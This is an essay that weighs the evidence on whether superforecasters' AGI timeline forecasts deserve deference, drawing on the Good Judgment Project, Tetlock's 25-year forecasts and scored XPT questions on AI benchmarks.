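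Goldstein's result is real, but it doesn't support the claim people cite it for. The best critique is *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022), a review by the research consultancy Arb. The winning method, "All Surveys Logit", combined recent forecasts from people who had stated probabilities directly, without trading. It gave more weight to those with better past accuracy, more expertise and more promising psychological test results. It then pushed the combined probability towards 0 or 1, which can help when forecasters hold different pieces of the evidence. For example, squaring the odds would turn 70% into about 84%.

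The pool contained thousands of ordinary forecasters and only a few dozen superforecasters. The review first described the winners as superforecasters, then corrected this after a reader objected. Good Judgment later confirmed that the study had no pool made up only of superforecasters. Even a 2017 article by Mellers and colleagues had made the same mistake.

The method of combining forecasts also seems to have mattered more than who made them. The Good Judgment Project's own prediction market did about as well as the analysts' market. A plain average of the project's forecasts did notably worse than the analysts, while another way of combining the forecasts beat the analysts by a third.

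The analysts' market apparently had little trading, which makes a price less reliable, and nobody has tried the winning algorithm on analysts' own probabilities. The reviewers suspect that doing so would have closed much of the gap. They have 85% confidence in their overall reading of this evidence. Goldstein's team picked the winning algorithm after seeing the scores, which normally makes a method look better than it is, but several of the project's other algorithms scored within 2% of it.

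In their reply, Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler concede that there is no direct comparison between superforecasters and the analysts, and that Good Judgment's website added to the confusion. They offer an indirect comparison based on a prediction market that the project ran only for superforecasters in the tournament's fourth year. Good Judgment's chief data scientist found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between that market and All Surveys Logit on the same questions. All Surveys Logit had beaten the analysts' market by 34.7% a year earlier, so superforecasters trading in a market would probably have beaten the analysts' market too.

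This argument has some merit. If markets are a poor way to combine forecasts, superforecasters matched the best algorithm even though their forecasts were combined in a market, while ordinary forecasters in a market had only matched the analysts. That suggests who was forecasting made a difference. But the two comparisons used different questions in different years, and failing to find a significant difference between two methods doesn't show that they are equally good. Superforecasters probably did better than the analysts, but putting a figure on their lead would be misleading.

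### Whether the analysts were experts

Even a clear win over the analysts' market wouldn't show that superforecasters beat experts on the experts' own subjects. Christian Ruhl, who has co-written a white paper on geopolitical forecasting, commented under Arb's review that analysts tend to specialise, while the tournament's questions covered a huge range of subjects. An expert on the Horn of Africa might have been betting on the price of the rouble. Participants chose their own questions, so they may have stuck to what they knew, or they may have chosen unfamiliar subjects for a change.

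It is also unclear how the market compares with the analysts' normal work. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, found that the market was significantly more accurate than traditional intelligence reports. But those reports use phrases such as "it is likely that", so five other analysts had to read them and estimate the probabilities the writers meant. Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell*, disputed the conclusion. According to Arb's review, he noticed that readers whose own forecasts were accurate also attributed accurate forecasts to the reports, with a correlation of 0.98 across the five. The reports' scores may therefore reflect the readers' forecasting ability more than the accuracy of the reports.

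Better data would settle whether superforecasters beat intelligence analysts, but the US intelligence community doesn't systematically score its own estimates, as Friedman and Zeckhauser explain in *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable*. Superforecasters have a long public record partly because they agreed to keep one. Outsiders can't tell whether analysts without such a record are worse or just as good.

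### Forecasters against everyone else

Arb's review looked beyond the analysts, comparing forecasters with the general public, simple statistical models and experts. Arb is 99% confident that good forecasters beat the general public, which it calls almost trivial because forecasters care more about current affairs and try harder. It is 95% confident that they beat simple statistical models. It reaches no such verdict on experts because it found surprisingly few studies, many of them poor. In some, the experts had aims other than accuracy, and others had too few experts to make a good combined forecast. In the study Arb considered best, forecasters and health professionals performed about equally well.

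The fairest test would compare a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts, combining both sets of forecasts in the same way. The only such study that technicalities and colleagues found is an unpublished extension of work by Sell and colleagues, in which the forecasters won by about 3%. If the experts had scored 0.200, where lower is better, the forecasters would have scored about 0.194. A lead that small could easily disappear with a different set of questions.

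Good Judgment objects that most of the research in the review doesn't include superforecasters. That is a fair complaint, and superforecasters might well have won by more than 3%. But it also means that people who claim superforecasters beat experts can't cite most of this research as support. The reviewers suspect that the bar for becoming a top forecaster is low, and give a 33% chance that expertise, basic training and a willingness to forecast regularly are enough to match the best. If so, practice at forecasting explains some of the gap between superforecasters and experts.

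The more recent fp21 review, which draws on over 100 books and articles, is more favourable to generalists. It reports that professionals with expertise in a region were no better at forecasting events there, that having a PhD didn't make working professionals more accurate, and that people with classified information did no better than outsiders. This is decent evidence that ordinary credentials are a poor guide to accuracy in geopolitics. But most of it compares professionals with each other, so it doesn't show how a trained, well-organised crowd of specialists would do against superforecasters.

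The same review reports that an AI system called ManticAI finished eighth in the autumn 2025 Metaculus competition, though its human opponents were mostly amateurs. Superforecasters were still beating the best AI systems when fp21 wrote, but that lead may not last, given how quickly AI systems are improving.

On geopolitics, then, Clara should trust superforecasters much more than a typical commentator or an ordinary crowd, and probably somewhat more than intelligence analysts. She has no good reason to trust them much more than a panel of specialists who state probabilities, practise forecasting, and have their forecasts combined properly. If such a panel disagreed with superforecasters about a ceasefire, giving the two equal weight would be a sensible default. The geopolitical record can't justify giving superforecasters much more than equal weight on AGI, where the specialists' knowledge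 may matter more.

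## Whether forecasting accuracy lasts over decades

The third premise of the argument for deference is that superforecasters are as accurate decades ahead as they are months ahead. Tetlock once doubted this. Long before the Good Judgment Project, he collected forecasts from political professionals for the study behind *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), and he later wrote that their accuracy "declined toward chance five years out". In *Superforecasting* (2015), written with the journalist Dan Gardner, he said he saw no evidence that anyone could make useful geopolitical or economic forecasts ten years ahead.

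The five-year finding is weaker than it sounds. Luke Muehlhauser, who reviewed the evidence on long-range forecasting for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, notes that only a few of the study's ten-year forecasts had come due by 2005, and that its "long-term" category mostly meant three to five years. Accuracy also fell less than he had first assumed, moving towards chance but not reaching it.

Superforecasters' own record covers even shorter periods, since most forecasts in the Good Judgment Project looked one to six months ahead. The few longer-range forecasts are encouraging. Muehlhauser reproduces an unpublished chart from the project that shows, roughly, how often forecasters were on the right side of 50% at different horizons. About 375 days before a question closed, ordinary forecasters did no better than chance, while superforecasters did much better than chance and about as well as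 they did at 125 days. Kokotajlo cites a finding that superforecasters looking 300 days ahead beat ordinary forecasters looking 100 days ahead.

As Muehlhauser thinks, the chart is compatible with superforecasters' accuracy declining fairly slowly beyond a year, but a year of data is little evidence about their accuracy on AGI. Their conditional median of 2047 was 21 years away when they gave it, so applying the chart to that date means extrapolating to about twenty times its length. The rate of decline also depends on the subject. Kokotajlo notes that information about the weather loses its value in days, while information about the climate stays useful for decades.

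### Forecasts from 1988 and 1997

The best direct evidence comes from forecasts that Tetlock collected in 1988 and 1997 and then set aside. He had asked some of the professionals he studied to forecast 5, 10 and 25 years ahead, and the last of those forecasts came due in 2022. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored them in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*.

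Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Both groups estimated the chance that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would declare itself a nuclear power and confirm it with a test explosion. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether a border would move or a region would secede. Tetlock chose these subjects because they change slowly, and he left out countries like Iceland that would have made the task too easy.

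Four people in 1988 counted as specialists in nuclear proliferation because they said they had spent a good part of their careers on nuclear weapons, strategy or proliferation. Eleven people counted in 1997 because they had written articles or other analysis on the subject. Nine people in 1997 counted as specialists in border disputes and secession by a similar test. Everyone else on each topic counted as a generalist, so a specialist on one topic could be a generalist on the other. The generalists were all highly educated. None of the specialists or generalists were superforecasters, because the label didn't exist yet.

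The table gives the Brier scores for the 25-year forecasts, along with the scores of two simple rules.

| | Nuclear proliferation | Border change and secession |
|---|---|---|
| How often change happened | 12% | 23% |
| Always answering 0% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Always answering the true frequency | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Generalists | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Specialists | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| All forecasters | 0.07 | 0.15 |

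Low scores are easy to get when events are rare, so a score of 0.07 over 25 years is less impressive than it looks beside the 0.08 that superforecasters achieved thirty days before a question resolved. Someone who knew nothing about individual countries and gave each a 12% chance of going nuclear would have scored about 0.12 × 0.88, or 0.10. The forecasters' error was about 30% lower than this baseline on proliferation and about 12% lower than the equivalent baseline on borders. This still shows skill, because nobody in 1988 or 1997 could have known the true frequencies in advance.

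*Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a follow-up commentary by the same researchers, used another measure, the area under the curve (AUC). The AUC is the probability that the forecasts rank a randomly chosen country that went nuclear above a randomly chosen country that didn't, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

The specialists' AUC on proliferation barely fell, from 0.98 at five years to 0.97 at 25, while the generalists' fell from 0.93 to 0.89. The specialists' advantage therefore grew with the horizon. On borders, the specialists had no advantage at any horizon, and both groups' AUC fell from about 0.86 to 0.75.

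The specialists did better mainly because they knew which countries to worry about. On average they gave Pakistan a 71% chance and North Korea 72%, compared with the generalists' 51% and 52%, and they were less worried about Iraq, Saudi Arabia and Taiwan. They were wrong about Iran, which they gave a 52% chance. One forecaster wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were about to declare and that North Korea was five to ten years away. India and Pakistan tested weapons the next year, and North Korea did so nine years after the forecast.

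Those dates also show a weakness in the 25-year result. Only three countries went nuclear, and because Tetlock asked about two of them in both years, the correct answer was yes five times. In only one of those five cases, the 1988 question about North Korea, did the event come more than ten years after the forecast, with the test in 2006. The forecasters still had to judge that Japan and Egypt would not go nuclear for 25 years, but they had almost no chance to show that they could foresee an event two decades away. Borders were a harder test because four of the nine changes came after year ten, and there the forecasters did only slightly better than a constant answer.

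Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge other problems with the study. The samples were small, and forecasters spent about a minute on each country. They could answer only in steps of ten percentage points, so 65% of their answers were zero. The researchers deliberately chose topics that forecasters had a reasonable chance of predicting, and they warn against broad conclusions. Extrapolating the trend in scores, they project that proliferation specialists would still beat a constant answer of 50% after 100 years. This is a weak test for rare events, because always answering 0% would also beat it.

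Even taken at face value, the result doesn't apply well to AGI. The specialists and generalists were about equally well calibrated on proliferation, and nearly all of the specialists' advantage came from telling likely countries from unlikely ones. AGI is a single event, so a forecaster can't show skill by ranking it against twenty other candidates. The question is when it will arrive, and this study contains very little evidence that anyone can predict the timing of an event decades ahead.

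These results also give little reason to prefer superforecasters to specialists. If forecasting AI is like forecasting nuclear proliferation, subject knowledge becomes more valuable as the horizon gets longer. If it is like forecasting border disputes, subject knowledge doesn't help, but nobody else forecasts very well either. Superforecasters might have done better than the generalists studied, who weren't selected for accuracy, but no superforecaster has a scored 25-year record to show it.

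### What older forecasts and forecasting websites add

Muehlhauser could learn little from the many long-range forecasts that companies, governments and futurists made in the twentieth century, mainly because so many were vague. A forecast from 1964 said that by 2000 automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". Nobody can say whether that came true without first deciding whether, for example, a chess computer counts as a high-IQ machine.

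Most of the precise forecasts came without probabilities, so it is unclear whether a forecaster who got half of them right was badly overconfident or had rightly given each a 50% chance. There was usually no simple rule to compare the forecasts with, which makes it hard to tell whether accurate ones reflected skill or easy questions. Few of the exercises included a plan to check the forecasts, so forecasters had little reason to try hard. Muehlhauser commissioned a new study of old forecasts and then advised against drawing major conclusions from it.

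*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) describes a review of predictions made in 1967 about the year 2000. About 80% of the predictions about computing and communications were correct, compared with less than half in every other field. This is a hopeful sign for forecasting AI, since it shows that people have predicted computing decades ahead at least once. But the percentages have the problems that Muehlhauser describes, and it is easier to predict that computers will become common than to predict the date of a particular breakthrough.

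Kott and Perconti also describe a study in which a forecast counted as correct if the event happened within 30% of the forecast horizon on either side of the predicted date. By that standard, a 2026 forecast that AGI will arrive in 2047 would be correct if AGI arrived between about 2041 and 2053. That might be precise enough for someone deciding whether to fund a ten-year project, but the test is much looser than the one superforecasters faced in the tournament.

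Forecasting websites provide probabilities and clear scores, but mostly over shorter periods. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, analysed 47,548 predictions from PredictionBook, where hobbyists post and judge their own questions. The Brier score was 0.162 for horizons under a year and 0.140 for horizons over five years, so the long-range forecasts looked better. On Metaculus, the community's forecasts were slightly worse at longer horizons.

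Forecasting accuracy depends partly on how far away the answer is. In *Range and Forecasting Accuracy*, niplav followed individual questions on Metaculus and PredictionBook and found that forecasts on the same question became more accurate as the answer approached. Comparing short questions with long ones gave an unclear result on Metaculus, and on PredictionBook the long questions were not harder. That comparison may hide the effect of distance, because people ask different questions about next month and about the next decade, and the distant ones may be easier.

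*Exploring metaculus community predictions*, a 2023 analysis, found practically no correlation between how long a question ran and how accurately the community forecast it. When a reader wanted to cite Metaculus on catastrophes decades away, the author replied that the site's record couldn't yet support this because only eight questions had forecasts from five years before they resolved. Prediction markets have far more data, but over shorter horizons. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) studied 353 million trades on two large markets, Kalshi and Polymarket, but its longest horizon category is "beyond one month". Prices in that category were too close to 50%. On Kalshi, the average correction would raise a price of 70% to about 75%.

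In the PredictionBook data, the longer the horizon, the more people overestimated how often events would happen. Rethink Priorities fitted a correction for horizons over five years that would turn a 50% forecast into 32%, though it tells readers not to take the formula too seriously. It thinks people may give plausible stories too much credit when the outcome is far off. Superforecasters may be less prone to this error than hobbyists, but it is the opposite of the most common complaint about their AGI forecasts, which is that they expect too little change.

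### How short questions can reward expecting little change

Nuño Sempere, a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety, worries that forecasters who practise on short questions pick up habits that will work badly on long ones. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* gives the example of assuming that things will change more slowly than they seem likely to. This works well over six months, when most governments survive and most treaties stay unsigned, but it may work badly over thirty years. Forecasters may not know they have the habit, and they can't correct it by practice because a thirty-year question takes thirty years to resolve.

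Sempere gives the example of a catastrophe that has a 2% chance of happening each year. Eric forecasts 0% every year, Fay forecasts 2%, and the catastrophe happens in year 50. For the first 49 years Eric has a perfect score, while Fay's total squared error grows by 0.02² = 0.0004 each year and reaches 0.0196. Anyone comparing their track records in year 49 would choose Eric.

In year 50 Eric's error is 1² = 1 and Fay's is 0.98² = 0.9604. Their totals are then:

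Eric: 49 × 0 + 1 = 1.00

Fay: 49 × 0.0004 + 0.9604 = 0.98

Fay was right all along, but she took half a century to overtake Eric, and even then she leads by only 2%. A four-year tournament has a 92% chance of ending before the catastrophe, with Eric ahead.

Logarithmic scoring would help. It gives a forecaster a penalty of −ln(p), where p is the probability they gave to what actually happened. Fay's total penalty after 50 years would be about 4.9, and Eric's would be infinite because he gave the catastrophe a probability of zero. Tetlock and colleagues recommend it for rare disasters for this reason. But Eric would still lead until the disaster happened, so it doesn't solve the problem of waiting.

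In their study, proliferation specialists in 1997 gave an average chance of 5% that somebody would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years, and generalists gave 13%. Nobody did, so the specialists scored better. If somebody had, the generalists would have scored better and would now seem more trustworthy. We can't tell from one outcome whose estimate was closer to the true risk.

Sempere's argument holds for single rare events, but tournaments include hundreds of questions. If 500 unrelated events each have a 2% chance, about ten will happen, and someone who always says 0% will soon score worse than someone who says 2%. Superforecasters also scored far better on the tournament questions than they would have by always predicting no change.

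The argument is stronger for changes that would affect nearly everything at once, because adding more questions to a tournament then helps little. A tournament held in a decade without a world war contains hundreds of questions, but only one outcome on whether a world war started. Sempere thinks forecasters may likewise have adapted to a period of fairly slow technological change. No four-year tournament could have included a change on the scale of AGI, so the selection of superforecasters never tested whether they could predict one.

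Even if superforecasters have a habit of expecting little change soon, it's hard to detect in their AGI forecasts. If the XPT superforecasters' median answers about Bostrom had been one person's forecasts, they would imply a yearly chance of AGI of about 0.1% before 2030, 1.1% from then until 2050, and 2.3% after that. Those numbers could come from such a habit, or from studying the evidence and concluding that AGI was decades away. A better place to look for the habit is the XPT's resolved questions, where simple no-change rules can compete with the superforecasters.

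In other evidence, long-range forecasters sometimes expected too much change and sometimes too little. PredictionBook's users expected too much. In the 1988 and 1997 forecasts, people overestimated the spread of nuclear weapons over 25 years by about six percentage points and underestimated border changes by about three. Clara should therefore trust superforecasters' dates less, but she shouldn't move them earlier just because short questions might have made them cautious.

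Samotsvety's forecasts are another reason that a strong record on short-term questions can't settle whose AGI forecast is right. Its members also have such a record, yet they gave AGI by 2050 about three times the probability that the XPT superforecasters did. The two groups used different definitions of AGI, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

### Whether AGI is like a slow trend

Some things decades away are easier to forecast than next month's news. Muehlhauser's collection includes a 1980 prediction that the world's population would reach 6.35 billion in 2000, and the actual figure was about 6.1 billion. Most of the people who would be alive in 2000 had already been born, and birth rates change slowly. The political scientist Daniel Treisman argues that predictability depends on how regular the causes are. He says the effect of economic development on whether a country becomes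 democratic, for example, is easier to predict over the long run than the short run.

Treisman also uses this idea to explain the nuclear results. Building a bomb takes known materials and skills, and a government that has them needs a reason to go ahead and a way to withstand the pressure against it. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that answers to about four questions might be enough to reproduce the specialists' forecasts. Border changes have far more varied causes, so there is no short list to learn. (Specialists have no advantage when a process is so regular that everyone can predict it, either.)

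AGI partly resembles the predictable cases because it depends in part on computing power and investment, which people can measure and extrapolate. Extrapolation has a good record with other technologies, though *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020), a research agenda, noted that nobody had shown it works as well for AI. A forecaster who can't name the year might still judge how fast the odds are rising. Tetlock and colleagues compare this to a structural engineer who can't say when a house will slide down a hill but can say how the risk depends on the slope and the soil.

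Nobody knows how much further AI must progress to reach AGI. Suppose an index of AI ability rises by 10 points a year, and everyone agrees that it will keep doing so. If AGI might need anywhere from 50 to 250 more points, it could still be anywhere from 5 to 25 years away. Better forecasting of the trend can't narrow that range, and researchers have no agreed list of ingredients for AGI as physicists do for a nuclear bomb. An engineer predicting when a house will slide down a hill can also draw on cases of other houses that did, but people disagree about which reference class is right for AGI.

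Judging by superforecasters' own forecasts, AGI no longer seems to be a slow-moving variable in Tetlock's sense. His study included only subjects where change happened in between 5% and 25% of cases over 25 years. The XPT superforecasters' 21% by 2050 would have fallen inside that range, but the LEAP panel's answers in 2026 imply about 40% by 2047, on a different definition. Even the evidence that favours long-range forecasting therefore comes from subjects more stable than superforecasters now think AGI is.

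Clara should therefore trust superforecasters' AGI forecasts more at short horizons than at long ones. The longest questions in their tournament record ran about a year, so on grounds of horizon alone she should hesitate to disagree with them about whether AGI will arrive within the next year. Her own question is about 2035, which is nine years away, and their unconditional median is in the mid-2050s, about thirty years away. At that distance, almost the only scored probabilities are from a few dozen professionals who spent about a minute on each country.

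## How superforecasters have done on AI questions that have resolved

The fourth premise of the argument for deference is that superforecasters' accuracy carries over from politics and economics to AI. Clara can test this without deciding whose view of AI is right, because some of the AI questions superforecasters answered in 2022 have now resolved. They did badly on the best-known of these questions, and worse than the experts, but the two groups were about equally accurate across all the XPT's resolved questions.

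### Four results from the XPT

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's questions had answers, and in September of that year the Forecasting Research Institute published a report scoring them. (The institute counts 172 questions in the whole tournament, not the 59 that participants worked through, presumably because it counts each forecast year within a question separately.)

The table shows the probability each group assigned to what happened on four AI questions, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. MATH, MMLU and QuALITY are benchmarks, fixed sets of test questions that researchers use to compare AI systems. Language models scored well above what most participants expected on all three.

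| Question | What it tests | Superforecasters | Experts | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Problems from mathematics contests, with no answers to choose from | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice exam questions, from high school to postgraduate level | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY | Multiple-choice questions about long passages of text | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
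| International Mathematical Olympiad | Gold-medal performance by 2025 in the leading contest for school students | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

On average, superforecasters gave these four outcomes a 9.7% probability and experts gave them 24.6%. The experts' forecasts weren't good either. If the four results had been independent, the chance of all four happening would have been about 1 in 500 under the experts' probabilities and about 1 in 32,000 under the superforecasters'.

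The Olympiad result held up on the next year's problems. According to *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), the AI systems that reached gold standard in 2025 all failed the sixth problem, which is usually the hardest, but in 2026 several systems got a perfect score of 42 out of 42.

The institute chose to highlight these four results. The 38 questions included other indicators of AI progress, and any forecaster will look worse on a list of the most surprising outcomes than on a random sample.

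### How far the four results should move Clara

The last column of the table gives likelihood ratios. Each one is the number of times more probable the experts thought the outcome was than the superforecasters did. Suppose Clara starts out thinking that the experts' picture of AI progress and the superforecasters' picture are equally likely to be the better one. If the four results were independent evidence, she could multiply the ratios:

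2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7 ≈ 65

She would then favour the experts by 65 to 1, or about 98%.

However, the four results are far from independent because they all stem from language models improving faster than people expected. Suppose both groups were really answering one question, whether language models would improve quickly, and that all four results were certain to follow if they did. Suppose also that superforecasters gave quick improvement a 10% chance and experts gave it 25%. Once Clara learns the MATH result, she knows that the models improved quickly, and she learns nothing new from the other three results. The ratio for all four together is 25 / 10 = 2.5, so she should favour the experts by 2.5 to 1, or about 71%.

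The truth must be somewhere in between. The groups clearly didn't treat the questions as identical, since superforecasters thought the QuALITY result almost nine times as likely as the Olympiad gold. If the four results were worth about two independent ones of average strength, the ratio would be about 8 to 1. That is decent evidence that the experts had a better idea of how fast language models would improve over three years. It is weaker evidence about AGI dates, because someone can predict three years of test scores correctly and still misjudge how far scores have to rise before AGI arrives.

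By the same arithmetic, the next big question may do little to show which group forecasts better. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm the existence of AGI by 2030, and experts gave 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1. If he doesn't, it will favour superforecasters by only 99 to 91, or about 1.09 to 1.

### What forecasters could have known in 2022

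Superforecasters had some warning that forecasts of progress on the MATH benchmark could be too low. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best scores on four benchmarks from Hypermind, a forecasting platform. The forecasters predicted that the best score on MATH would be 12.7% in mid-2022, but it was 50.3%. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that he and the experts he had talked to also underestimated progress.

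Most of that jump came from Minerva, a Google language model with extra training on mathematical text. It raised the record from about 7% to about 50% just as the XPT's first forecasts were due. In that first round, superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that the best score in 2024 would be above 55%. By June 2023, the record was 69.6%.

The AI experts' first forecasts were much higher than the superforecasters'. Steinhardt suggests that the experts may have heard about Minerva in time and that the superforecasters may have run out of time to look, which would explain part of the gap. But superforecasters could read about Minerva before the final round in October, and they raised their forecasts, though not by enough. At least one participant knew about the Hypermind result and called it "a warning to not underestimate future progress".

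In 2023 the XPT questions hadn't resolved, so Steinhardt judged the forecasts against newer ones from Metaculus. For each group, he took the score that the group gave the true result only a 5% chance of beating. The Metaculus forecasts implied that this chance was 25% on MATH and 50% on MMLU for the superforecasters' scores, and 15% and 30% for the AI experts' scores. Overall, he ranked Metaculus and himself roughly level at the top, followed by the XPT's AI experts, the XPT's superforecasters and Hypermind. When the institute scored the two XPT groups two years later, the AI experts again came out ahead of the superforecasters.

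Steinhardt calls the Hypermind forecasters superforecasters too, but he uses the word for any generalist with a strong track record. One participant recalled that Hypermind's website at first limited how wide a forecast could be, which would have forced forecasters to sound more certain than they were.

A review of the field, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), cites Steinhardt's experiment as showing that AI experts and superforecasters both systematically underestimated progress. That describes the first year well but is too simple for the second, when Steinhardt thought the experts had done "pretty well" and better than the generalists.

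Not every group of forecasters has underestimated AI progress as those in the XPT did. Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, analysed a Metaculus tournament on AI progress and found no evidence of bias either way. It checked where each true answer fell within the range that the crowd had forecast. If the crowd was unbiased, the answers should be spread evenly, with about as many in the top tenth of the range as in any other tenth. If it consistently expected too little progress, the answers should cluster near the top. They didn't, and forecasts about two years ahead weren't clearly worse than forecasts under a year ahead.

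### Results outside AI

The XPT's forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost about $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, but the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Plants that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, but the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. Both groups expected too much change in climate technology and too little in AI, so neither had a general bias towards slow change.

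In all six of these results, superforecasters expected less change than the experts. This made them more accurate than the experts when a technology moved slowly, as with green hydrogen, and less accurate when it moved fast, as with the MATH benchmark. If they bring the same caution to AGI, their accuracy relative to the experts will again depend on the speed of progress, which Clara can't infer from their record.

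Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields had nearly identical accuracy. The gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, about the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and wasn't statistically significant. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose average score would have ranked at about the 3rd percentile of XPT participants.

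This overall result supports giving the two groups equal weight on a question chosen at random, but Clara is asking about AI. She has a broad sample that is mostly about other subjects and four closely related results about AI. Those four should count for more than their number suggests because they are about her subject, but they can't overturn everything else.

The XPT's individual forecasters also failed to beat two rules that take no skill, predicting no change and predicting that the current trend would continue. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of many participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that the medians beat the no-change rule, but they did not beat the trend rule.

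Neither rule can replace superforecasters in predicting when AGI will arrive. A forecaster who assumes no change will predict that AGI never arrives, and one who extends a trend still has to decide what level on it counts as AGI. But on questions where a trend existed, extending it did as well as superforecasters did, which undermines the idea that they have a special ability to foresee technological change.

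### Whether accurate forecasters hold a particular long-run view

One aim of the XPT was to find out whether short-run accuracy could show whose long-run views to trust. Discussion changed few minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that specialists stayed more pessimistic than superforecasters about long-run threats, especially from AI. If the most accurate people in both groups had shared a view, an outsider could still have followed them.

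The Forecasting Research Institute divided participants in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) into four groups by their accuracy on 38 resolved questions, then compared the groups' estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were all close to zero and none was statistically significant, so the results don't show that better forecasters were more or less worried. However, 38 questions measure a person's accuracy only roughly, which may have hidden a weak relationship.

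The institute reported this comparison for risks, not for AGI dates, and someone can expect AGI in 2035 and still think it will be safe. The nearest thing to a test of dates comes from a survey that the website AI Digest ran around the start of 2025, in which 421 people forecast AI progress over the year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares those who expected "high-level machine intelligence" (machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers) by 2030 with those who expected it later. The two groups were about equally accurate, and the slight advantage of those with later dates was not significant.

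Clara can learn little about superforecasters from this survey. The respondents were mostly early in their AI careers. Half expected such machines by 2030, and 90% by 2040. The survey compared people with early dates to people with slightly later ones, and hardly anyone in it gave a date like 2047 or 2060.

Benchmark scores are a poor guide to AGI dates. People who expected AGI early tended to forecast faster progress on benchmarks, but the correlation was weak. Ege Erdil, who co-founded the AI company Mechanize, has argued that AGI is decades away, and part of his disagreement with forecasters who expect it sooner is about how much benchmarks measure. If a benchmark score is higher than they forecast, someone with this view can accept that they were wrong about the benchmark without changing their AGI date.

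### Benchmarks and real-world impact

A defender of superforecasters could make a similar argument about the XPT results, that superforecasters were perhaps wrong about tests but right about everything that matters more, such as how much useful work AI does. Benchmark tasks are tidier than real work. Epoch AI gives the example of RE-Bench, a set of machine learning problems in which the AI system gets quick feedback on each attempt, whereas real AI research can involve millions of lines of code. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has written that models become impressive as fast as people who expect AGI soon predict, but become useful only as fast as people who expect it later predict.

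The AI Digest survey tested both kinds of forecast on the same people. The table shows the median forecasts for the end of 2025.

| Question | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: open-ended machine learning problems (1 is the level of a human expert) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath: extremely hard mathematics problems | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing real faults in software | 88% | 80.9% |
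| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench: tasks from professional hacking competitions | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Share of Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

If Patel were right, people with such early dates should have predicted the benchmarks about right and overestimated revenue. They were about right on most of the benchmarks, but their revenue forecast was barely half the actual figure.

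Respondents underestimated revenue partly because the survey gave them a starting figure of $4.7 billion that was several months old. The real figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but even tripling the correct figure would still have been far too low, at $19.2 billion, because revenue grew about 4.8 times.

Superforecasters and experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) forecast how much developers would spend on the largest AI training runs, which produce new models. The median superforecaster's forecast for 2024 was $35 million, according to Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs*. Epoch AI's estimate for 2023 was already $60 million. The experts' median for 2024 was $60 million, which was also low if spending kept growing. For the rest of the decade, superforecasters' answers implied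 growth of about 6% to 11% a year, while Epoch AI assumed 34% to 91%.

Epoch AI also mentions a 2025 study in which superforecasters and biology experts drastically underestimated how much language models could help people with biological work. Help with biological work is closer to a practical effect than a score on MATH is.

Some evidence supports the defender. The survey's respondents expected public concern about AI to rise much more than it did. *2025 in AI predictions*, which collects and checks bold public predictions about AI, found that those made about 2025 mostly overestimated AI's abilities, though it notes that people who expect dramatic progress are more likely to make notable predictions.

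Revenue is also an imperfect measure of impact, because a company can pay for AI tools that don't make it more productive, and some of the revenue comes from people trying a new product. A better measure would be how much work people do with AI. The experts on the LEAP panel expect AI to assist with 18% of American work hours by 2030, up from about 4% in late 2024, while the public expects 10%. Nobody can score these forecasts yet. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that superforecasters mostly agreed with the experts in the panel's first three waves, and expected slightly less progress where they differed.

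How much this objection helps superforecasters depends on the definition of AGI. LEAP defines AGI by what an AI system can do and what it costs to run, so a system could meet the definition before many companies had adopted it. Underestimating AI's abilities is therefore directly relevant to the 2047 date. The objection is stronger for definitions that require AI to transform the economy, as one in the XPT's follow-up survey did, because an economy can take decades to adopt a technology.

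### LEAP forecasts that are coming due

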